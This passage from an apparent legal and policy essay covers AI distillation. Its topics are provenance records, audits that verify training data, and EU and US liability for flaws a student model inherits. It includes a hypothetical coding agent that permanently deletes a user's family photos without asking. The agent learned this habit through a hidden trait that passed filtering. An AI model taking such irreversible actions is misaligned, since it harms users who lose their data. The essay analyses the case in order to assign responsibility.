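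Most of the outside models have open weights, but Gemini 3 does not, and Google's 2024 terms for the Gemini API banned developing competing models. NVIDIA may have had permission or used Gemini for something the current terms allow. The form has no question about the licence for synthetic data, so readers can't tell whether either is true.

The synthetic-data section also doesn't cover every possible teacher model. NVIDIA lists WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M among its public datasets, and both are large collections of people's conversations with chatbots, including OpenAI's. NVIDIA may have used only the users' questions and had models of its choice answer them, but the summary doesn't specify. The summary also mentions two "safety judge models" that removed harmful samples, but doesn't name them, which the form allows.

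The summary has other limits as an audit trail. It covers a whole family of models at once, so a company that uses the small Nano model can't tell which of the 60 teacher models contributed to it. It also doesn't link to the teachers' own summaries. Many teachers may not have one, since the tracker includes no summary from Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai.

AI Accountability Lab gives NVIDIA's summary a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 gets a D+ for both. These grades measure the quality of the documents, and a well-written summary could still be false.

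### Model cards, inventories and licence errors

Long before these laws, developers voluntarily published model cards, short documents describing their models. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study that found only 44.2 per cent of models on Hugging Face had a card. Laboratories with more staff don't necessarily document their models better. When Thinking Machines released its Inkling model, the programmer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in its training-data documentation.

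Some cards are more helpful. Microsoft built MAI-DS-R1 from DeepSeek's R1, and its *MAI-DS-R1-FP8 / data_summary_card.md* gives the month Microsoft first used the training data and the reason it chose that data. Microsoft wanted the model to answer questions on previously blocked topics while keeping R1's reasoning. This information is of some use to a customer worried about inherited political restrictions.

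Hugging Face also has a base-model field, which lets a developer link a model to the one it started from and state whether it is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a compressed copy. All of these involve inherited weights. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and was trained on R1's answers. Its developer can list Qwen in the field, but there is no obvious place in it for R1.

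Software inventories could fill that gap. Many companies keep an inventory of each program's components so they can find every affected product when a component proves faulty. SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used formats for these inventories, now cover AI models and datasets. In SPDX 3.0, a developer can record that Quill generated a dataset and that Rowan Code trained on it. A developer could also list a judge's scores as a dataset, though neither format requires this.

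An inventory inherits any errors in the entries that people copy into it. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources and compared the original licences with those shown on popular hosting sites. It found licence omission rates above 70 per cent and error rates above 50 per cent on those sites. If Rowan had copied a dataset's licence from the download page, its record could have been complete but wrong. A careful developer would trace the dataset back to the model that generated it and save the terms that applied to whoever collected the model's answers.

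### Checking whether a record is true

A developer can make its records hard to alter later with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Suppose Rowan gives h₃, the fingerprint for its third batch, to an outside auditor in March. If someone at Rowan rewrites the first record in July, h₁ changes, which changes h₂ and then h₃, so h₃ no longer matches the auditor's copy. A digital signature can show who made each entry. The auditor doesn't need to see the records until there is a dispute, which makes the method attractive to companies with secrets. However, the method can't detect a record that was false when Rowan wrote it.

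Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a stronger check, called proof of training data, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer gives an auditor its training data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor reruns randomly chosen stretches of training between saved copies and checks that each ends with nearly the same weights as the next copy. If the developer used undisclosed data in one of those stretches, the weights should differ.

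The chance of catching this depends on how much the auditor repeats. If m of n stretches contain hidden data and the auditor repeats k of them,

chance of testing at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

If 20 of 1,000 stretches of training contain hidden data, repeating 50 stretches chosen at random gives about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20. For a leading model, repeating even that 5 per cent of the training could be very expensive.

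This method also verifies the text but not who wrote it. A developer could hand over all the Claude answers it trained on, label them as its contractors' work, and the repeated training would still match perfectly. To catch this, an auditor would need the teacher's access logs or a lineage test that points to a teacher missing from the record. Anthropic could compute fingerprints of the answers it sent to suspicious accounts and let the auditor compare them with the student's training files, without either company seeing the other's data. Paraphrasing the answers would defeat an exact match.

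An outside audit with legal powers can go further. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access the Commission can demand when it evaluates a model, which can include the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission may appoint independent experts, and may require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer can't watch the evaluation. These powers concern access to the model, so for training records the Commission would rely more on its separate power to demand information.

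The AI Office began using that power on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had published no summary. The office will not check whether a developer trained on particular works, so it may take a complaint to reveal that a summary left out a teacher model. Mätzler notes that the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. They may be the most likely source of such complaints, because an engineer who ran the distillation knows which model was the teacher.

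### Secrecy and forbidden teachers

A list of teacher models reveals something about how a company builds its models, and a full record of prompts and scores would reveal far more. The EU's form therefore doesn't require developers to disclose the proportions in which they mix their data. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the European policy group Open Future, argues that the form greatly weakens the openness that accountability requires.

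Publishing everything might not help the public much. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, compares data transparency rules to nutrition labels and argues that the people designing the rules have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. A patient can do little with a list of 60 models. The clinic's software supplier could use the list to decide what to test, and an investigator would want the stored answers and scores. It seems sensible to publish the teachers' names, tell business customers about each teacher's known flaws, and keep the full record for auditors and, in a lawsuit, the court.

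Secrecy is easier to manage than a developer's incentive to leave out a model it was forbidden to learn from. If Alder names Claude on the EU form, it gives Anthropic written evidence of a breach, though under Anthropic's terms Alder could normally owe no more than the $30,000 it paid for access. If it leaves Claude out, it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even a 1 per cent chance of the maximum fine would cost it €150,000 on average, so on these figures naming Claude is cheaper.

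The calculation changes if Alder also expects to lose its account or face a court order against its chatbot. For a Chinese laboratory, an admission could lead to American sanctions. The AI Office would also have to discover the omission and decide that it deserved a large fine. Disclosure rules will therefore work best on developers who were permitted to use their teacher models, as with most of the models on NVIDIA's list. A summary that names no closed model is weak evidence that the developer didn't use one.

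### Web pages with no known author

Even an honest developer can't name the models behind most AI-written web pages, because few such pages identify them. DeepSeek says it noticed OpenAI answers on some of the web pages used to train V3, but didn't include them intentionally. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* points out that the company's disclosure doesn't clearly separate pages DeepSeek crawled itself from existing public datasets. That distinction would help an investigator judge whether such answers were included by accident.

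The EU form requires developers to list the websites that supplied the most content, but not to estimate how much of that content was written by AI models. For each page, a developer could store the address, the date and the result of an AI-text detector, and list the author as unknown. If an investigator later found a watermark or another model's traits in the student model, these entries would at least show which pages to examine. They could also support an innocent explanation, provided the developer had recorded them in a hash chain before anyone accused it.

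## Who is liable for an inherited flaw

Records may show that a flaw came from another company's model, but somebody still has to pay for the damage. No court appears to have decided a case about harm from a flaw that one model learned from another developer's model. Under existing law, the injured person's best claim is usually against the company that sold the faulty product. That company will find it hard to recover the money from the developer whose model passed on the flaw.

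Suppose a company called Aspen sells access to a coding model that tends to delete files when an instruction is ambiguous. Another company, Beech, has the model write plans for organising files, discards every plan that deletes anything, and trains its own coding agent on the 20,000 that remain. Both companies built their models on the same open-weight base model. The models in Dang and colleagues' experiment also shared a base model, and a similar habit passed from one to the other through filtered plans.

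Clara, a hobbyist in Munich, asks Beech's agent to free up space on her home computer. The agent permanently deletes eleven years of family photographs, and she has no other copy. A recovery firm charges her €1,800 and saves about half of them. In the same week, a small design company loses client files worth €40,000 in the same way.

The case has three versions. In the first, Aspen gave Beech written permission to train on plans written by Aspen's model. In the second, Beech trained on those plans despite terms that forbade it. In the third, Beech's own model wrote the plans and Aspen's model only graded them.

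### Clara's claim against Beech

Clara does not have to show that Beech was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain damage that their defective products cause, whether or not they were at fault. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An agent that Beech released earlier would fall under the 1985 directive, although a later update that substantially changed the agent's risks could count as a new product.

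A directive takes effect through national laws. The German parliament scheduled its vote on the product liability bill for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release announced that the bill had passed that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*) reports that consumers will also be able to claim for lost data.

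Austria is late in implementing the directive, and on 4 December its government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). If Clara lived in Vienna, she could not rely on the directive against a private company. An Austrian court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might have a claim against the state for the delay.

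The directive covers only some kinds of loss. Clara can recover the €1,800 because she kept the photographs for private use, but compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law. If she could have restored the photographs from a backup for free, she would have had no material loss to claim.

The design company gets no compensation under the directive, which covers only natural persons and excludes data they use for work, even if they also use it privately. This leaves out many people who pay for coding agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes a similar point about financial agents, noting that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan makes the client bear the losses its agent causes.

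Clara must show that the agent lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) explains that a court can judge this from how software behaves, without examining its code. It also cautions that some software errors are unavoidable. An agent that occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder would probably pass this test, but one that permanently erases photographs without asking probably would not. A warning in Beech's terms would not be enough to make the agent safe.

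Several presumptions help Clara if the technical evidence is difficult. A court must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if Beech fails to disclose required evidence. If proof would be excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example of technology complex enough to justify this. Beech can try to rebut each presumption, but the agent's log would probably show the command that deleted the photographs.

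None of this requires Clara to know where the agent's habit came from, so her claim against Beech is the same in all three versions. Blaming Aspen would not reduce what Beech owes her, because a third party's contribution is not grounds for a reduction. Her own fault can be, so Beech might argue that she should have kept a backup.

Beech could also argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw. This "development-risk" defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what Beech's engineers knew. Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025, so Beech could not easily claim that the risk was unknown. Testing the model with a few hundred ambiguous instructions on a disposable computer would probably have revealed this flaw, even if Beech did not understand hidden traits. The defence would be stronger for a habit that appears only after a rare trigger.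 Member states may remove the defence for particular types of product.

### Whether Aspen's answers are a component

If Beech went bankrupt, Clara might want to sue Aspen. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* treats an AI model as a possible component. A model is fairly clearly a component when a product sends requests to it while running, but it is much less clear whether training data is one, because the finished agent contains only weights that the data helped to shape.

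Clara could point to the definition of a component, which covers "any item, whether tangible or intangible", including raw material, that is part of a product. The directive does not treat information as a product, but one recital suggests that not every component has to be a product in its own right. The recital requires this only when someone has integrated the component outside the manufacturer's control.

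Aspen still has the better argument. Beech used the plans to adjust the agent's weights but did not ship the plans with the agent. Counting everything that influences how a company makes a product as a component would include the textbooks its engineers learned from. Clara would also have to show that the plans were defective and made the agent defective. Because Beech had filtered the plans, a court would have to find 20,000 harmless-looking documents unsafe because of their combined effect on one kind of model. Even then, a component's manufacturer is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, and Beech chose the base model, the tasks and the filter.

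Clara's lawyers might instead argue that Aspen's model is the defective product. The European Law Institute would hold a developer responsible for harmful information that its system generates, but not for information that it merely displays. Its example is an AI-written poultice recipe that tells the user to leave the poultice on for eight hours instead of eight minutes. That user follows the advice directly, whereas Aspen's plans went through another company's filter and training process before anyone was hurt. National law determines whether such an indirect cause is enough for liability.

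Permission would help this claim a little, because Aspen would have known that Beech meant to train on the plans. If Aspen's terms forbade training, Aspen would argue that it had no duty to make the model safe for that purpose. Products have to be safe under some foreseeable misuse, and companies that complain about distillation clearly foresee it. However, a recital limits foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and a court might decide that a breach of contract falls outside that definition.

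The argument is weakest if Aspen's model only graded plans. A digital service can be a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, but Beech's finished agent works without the grading service.

The developer of the base model may be exempt. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects. It is unclear how far this exclusion protects a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services, because free supply can still be commercial. Some open-weight licences restrict what people may do with the model, so it may not count as open-source software. The same questions would arise if Aspen had published its model and Beech had run a copy.

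Clara would also have trouble getting evidence from Aspen. Once she has presented a plausible claim against Beech, a court can order Beech to disclose relevant records and even compile new documents, with protection for trade secrets. Those records might name Aspen, but the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. Clara could use the directive's disclosure rules against Aspen only if she sued it and presented enough evidence to make that claim plausible too.

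### When changing a model makes a company its provider

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider of a model or system rather than on those who only use it. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that distillation generally creates a new model and makes the company that performs it the provider, especially if another company developed the teacher. They would also treat that company as a manufacturer under product liability law.

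The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use computing power to decide when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The threshold is one third of the computing power that went into the original. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the base model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. If Beech's 20,000 plans contain 20 million tokens, training on them takes about 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/250,000 of the threshold, so Beech does not become a provider of the model.

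Hacker and Holweg accept the threshold as a starting point but would also ask whether the change creates serious risks, because a small amount of training can greatly alter a model's behaviour. This seems sensible, since 64 plans were enough in one run of the file-deletion experiment. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Act does not explicitly apply "substantial modification" to fine-tuning general-purpose models.

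The answer matters more to regulators than to Clara. Beech is a manufacturer because it develops the agent and sells it under its own name. The product liability rule on substantial modification mainly covers companies that alter a product already on the market. It could apply to the base model, but Beech never altered Aspen's model. Provider status could still help Clara indirectly, because the agent would be presumed defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage she suffered.

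The design company would have to rely on its contract with Beech or on national laws that require proof of fault. Hacker and Holweg believe that a breach of the AI Act could support a claim for damages in Germany, because the Act protects individuals as well as the public. Their argument is less convincing for lost client files than for an injury, since the Act is mainly meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

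A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to a system. Lawmakers remained divided over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

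### American law

If Clara lived in California, she would first have to argue that the agent is a product. US law on this is unsettled and varies by state. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, killed himself. A federal court in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court reviewed the ruling.

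Clara's claim fits that distinction well, because her complaint is about something the software did. A recent Los Angeles verdict described by the European Law Institute also offers her some encouragement, since the jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms. Neither case involved a flaw that one model had learned from another.

The Florida court also let the mother proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. She claimed Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the chatbot app. This follows the component-supplier rule in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. A supplier is liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating a sound component into a product and the integration made the product defective.

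Written permission alone would probably not count as substantial participation. A grading service that Beech paid to use would probably not count either, unless Aspen had designed the scoring rule for Beech's agent. If Beech trained in secret, Aspen did not participate. Clara would have a much better case if Aspen's engineers had helped Beech choose tasks and adjust the training.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Beech therefore could not defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to delete the photographs. Both companies could still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame each other.

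Congress may change the rules. The AI LEAD Act, which senators proposed in September 2025, would create federal product liability claims against AI developers. The European Law Institute also lists a draft bill from March 2026 and reports doubts that either bill will pass. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, is working on principles for AI liability, but these would not bind courts.

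Even if Beech's agent is a defective product, American product liability law may not cover the lost data. It usually covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, and leaves purely financial loss to contract law. In insurance disputes, courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as property damage.

### What each company should have done

A negligence claim requires Clara to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal appeals court suggested that a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

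cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose a test with 500 ambiguous instructions would have cost Beech $2,000 and prevented the losses. Each year, one in 10,000 of Beech's 50,000 customers loses data worth $1,500. The expected loss is $7,500 a year, so Beech should have run the test. Beech also chose the training data, and only Beech could test the finished agent before release.

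Aspen has less excuse if it knew about the habit. Adding a sentence about it to the documentation would have taken almost no effort and would have helped Aspen's own customers too. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 case in which Germany's highest civil court held that Google had to act once it knew its autocomplete feature was producing harmful suggestions. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that has learned of a dangerous habit in its model. According to MLex, failing to reveal a model's relevant limitations under the EU's disclosure duties might even lead to a presumption that the model is defective.

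Aspen would reply that it owed a warning to its own customers, not to Beech's. California's supreme court considered a similar argument in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), which concerned a supplier of raw asbestos. The court held that such a supplier has a duty to warn people who use the finished products, but can meet it by warning the manufacturer if it reasonably relies on the manufacturer to pass the warning on. If the same rule applies to training data, one clear email to Beech could have protected Aspen.

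Hacker and Holweg favour duties for developers at the start of the chain, because one company can often fix a problem more cheaply than thousands of its customers could. This argument is good when the teacher has a known flaw, but much weaker when the flaw appears only in some students, since Aspen cannot test models it does not know exist.

| Version | Argument against Aspen | Argument against Beech | Who would probably bear the loss |
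|---|---|---|---|
| With permission | It knew Beech would train on the plans and could have disclosed the habit | It chose the plans and did not test the agent properly | Beech, or both if Aspen knew of the habit |
| Against Aspen's terms | It should have warned all its customers anyway | It hid the training, so Aspen could not give specific advice | Beech |
| Judge only | Its model gave high scores to risky plans | It wrote the plans and decided how to use the scores | Beech |

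Clara never agreed to Aspen's terms, so Beech's breach of them does not automatically defeat her claim against Aspen. The breach mainly makes the harm harder for Aspen to foresee and prevent. The analysis of the second version would be very different if Aspen had suspected distillation and deliberately put destructive examples into its answers.

### Where causation is likely to fail

To make Aspen pay, Clara or Beech would have to prove that outputs from Aspen's model caused the habit. Hacker and Holweg suggest testing the original model. They would hold its provider liable if it produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases, or another company liable if the harm appears only after that company's changes.

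This works well when a company makes changes directly to a model, but it can mislead in distillation. Aspen's model and Beech's agent might both delete files even though Beech's agent learned to do so from other material. A student can also acquire a trait that is related to its teacher's but not the same.

A better test is to train a control agent in the same way on plans from a different source:

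share due to Aspen = (rate with Aspen's plans − control rate) / rate with Aspen's plans

Suppose Beech's agent deletes files in 8 per cent of ambiguous tasks and the control agent in 3 per cent. Aspen's plans then account for 5/8 of the deletions, or about 63 per cent, so they more likely than not caused any particular deletion. If the control rate were 5 per cent, the share would fall to 38 per cent and the claim would probably fail. The share passes 50 per cent only if Aspen's plans more than double the deletion rate. A US federal appeals court applied the same arithmetic to a drug in 1995, when the *Daubert* case returned to it, though other courts have been more flexible.

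The effect of grading may be much smaller. If an agent trained on Aspen's grades deleted files in 4 per cent of tasks, and one trained on a neutral judge's grades did so in 3 per cent, Aspen's share would be 25 per cent. For training on text, the file-deletion experiment gives a share of 67 per cent if the teacher and student have the same base model, but the share may be zero if their base models differ.

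German courts generally require more than a bare probability, so even 63 per cent might not be enough. The directive's presumptions may not solve this problem, because they concern the link between a defective product and the damage, whereas Clara has to show that Aspen's plans made Beech's agent defective. A court could extend the presumptions to that earlier link, but the directive does not expressly require it.

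Clara would also need Beech's cooperation, or a court order, to run the comparison. A lineage test on the finished agent could not replace that comparison. If Beech had deleted its training data, or had mixed Aspen's plans with material from ten other models, it might be impossible to establish Aspen's share.

### Contract terms that shift the loss

Beech cannot use its terms of service to avoid paying Clara under the EU directive, which overrides any clause that excludes or limits liability to an injured person. It has more freedom to limit its liability to the design company. If their contract caps that liability at a year's subscription of €240, and German law allows the cap, the design company bears nearly all of its €40,000 loss.

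After paying Clara, Beech may seek a contribution from any other company that is liable to her under the directive. If Aspen's plans are not a component, Beech will normally have to rely on its contract with Aspen or on ordinary negligence law. AI companies commonly disclaim any warranty that outputs are accurate and tell customers to check them. Suppose Beech paid Aspen €50,000 in fees over the past year and then pays 600 customers €1,800 each, or €1.08 million in total. With a liability cap like the one in Anthropic's commercial terms, Beech could recover at most €50,000 from Aspen.

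Permission gives Beech a chance to negotiate better terms. It could ask Aspen to disclose known flaws and to cover Beech's losses (an indemnity) if Aspen has concealed one. Aspen would probably charge more for this or refuse, since it cannot control how Beech trains its agent. An indemnity for flaws Aspen knows about seems more realistic than one for every habit that might pass to a student model.

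Beech's position is worse if it broke Aspen's terms. Aspen could refuse to contribute, and many contracts require a customer to indemnify the supplier for claims arising from forbidden use. If Clara sued Aspen successfully, Aspen might recover what it paid from Beech. Liability in a judge-only arrangement depends on the same kinds of clause, although Beech might obtain a specific promise about how reliably the model grades.

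Open-weight licences usually offer even less protection. Under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, developers supply a model "as is" and disclaim liability as far as the law permits. A developer whose model learns from five such models may be unable to recover its losses from anyone. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can also agree not to seek a contribution from a small company that supplied a defective software component, though the injured person can still sue both.

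### Text the teacher memorised

A student model can also inherit a third party's copyrighted text. Suppose Aspen's model has memorised a song and reproduces the lyrics in several answers, and Beech trains on those answers. Beech's training file now contains the lyrics, and its own model may later reproduce them for a customer. Aspen's permission does not help, because Aspen cannot license a song it does not own. Copying the lyrics from Aspen's answers can still infringe, even though Beech never saw the original.

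The songwriter could object to the training file, the finished model or the lyrics it writes. In the United States, fair use might excuse the training but not the lyrics that Beech's model later produces.

It is harder to decide whether the model itself contains a copy. In November 2025, a court in Munich found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while a court in London found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures it learned from. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, write that US courts have not yet decided the question. They expect courts to find a copy only if the work is easy to extract from the model.

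On that approach, courts would have to test Beech's model separately from Aspen's. Aspen's model might easily reproduce the whole song while Beech's reproduces only a line, or none of it. If Beech's model did contain a copy, making the model could infringe copyright, and so could downloading its weights, even if nobody asked for the song. Fair use might still be a defence.

Causation is usually easier to prove for the lyrics than for the deletion habit, because an investigator can search Beech's training file for them. If Aspen's model only graded answers, Beech's model must have learned the lyrics elsewhere, although high scores from Aspen's model could make it more likely to repeat them.

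Large AI companies often promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. These promises commonly exclude unauthorised use, so Beech would probably have no protection if it broke Aspen's terms. Even if Aspen gave Beech permission, the promise might cover only the answers from Aspen's model and not what Beech's model later writes. Beech would need an indemnity that specifically covers models trained on those answers.
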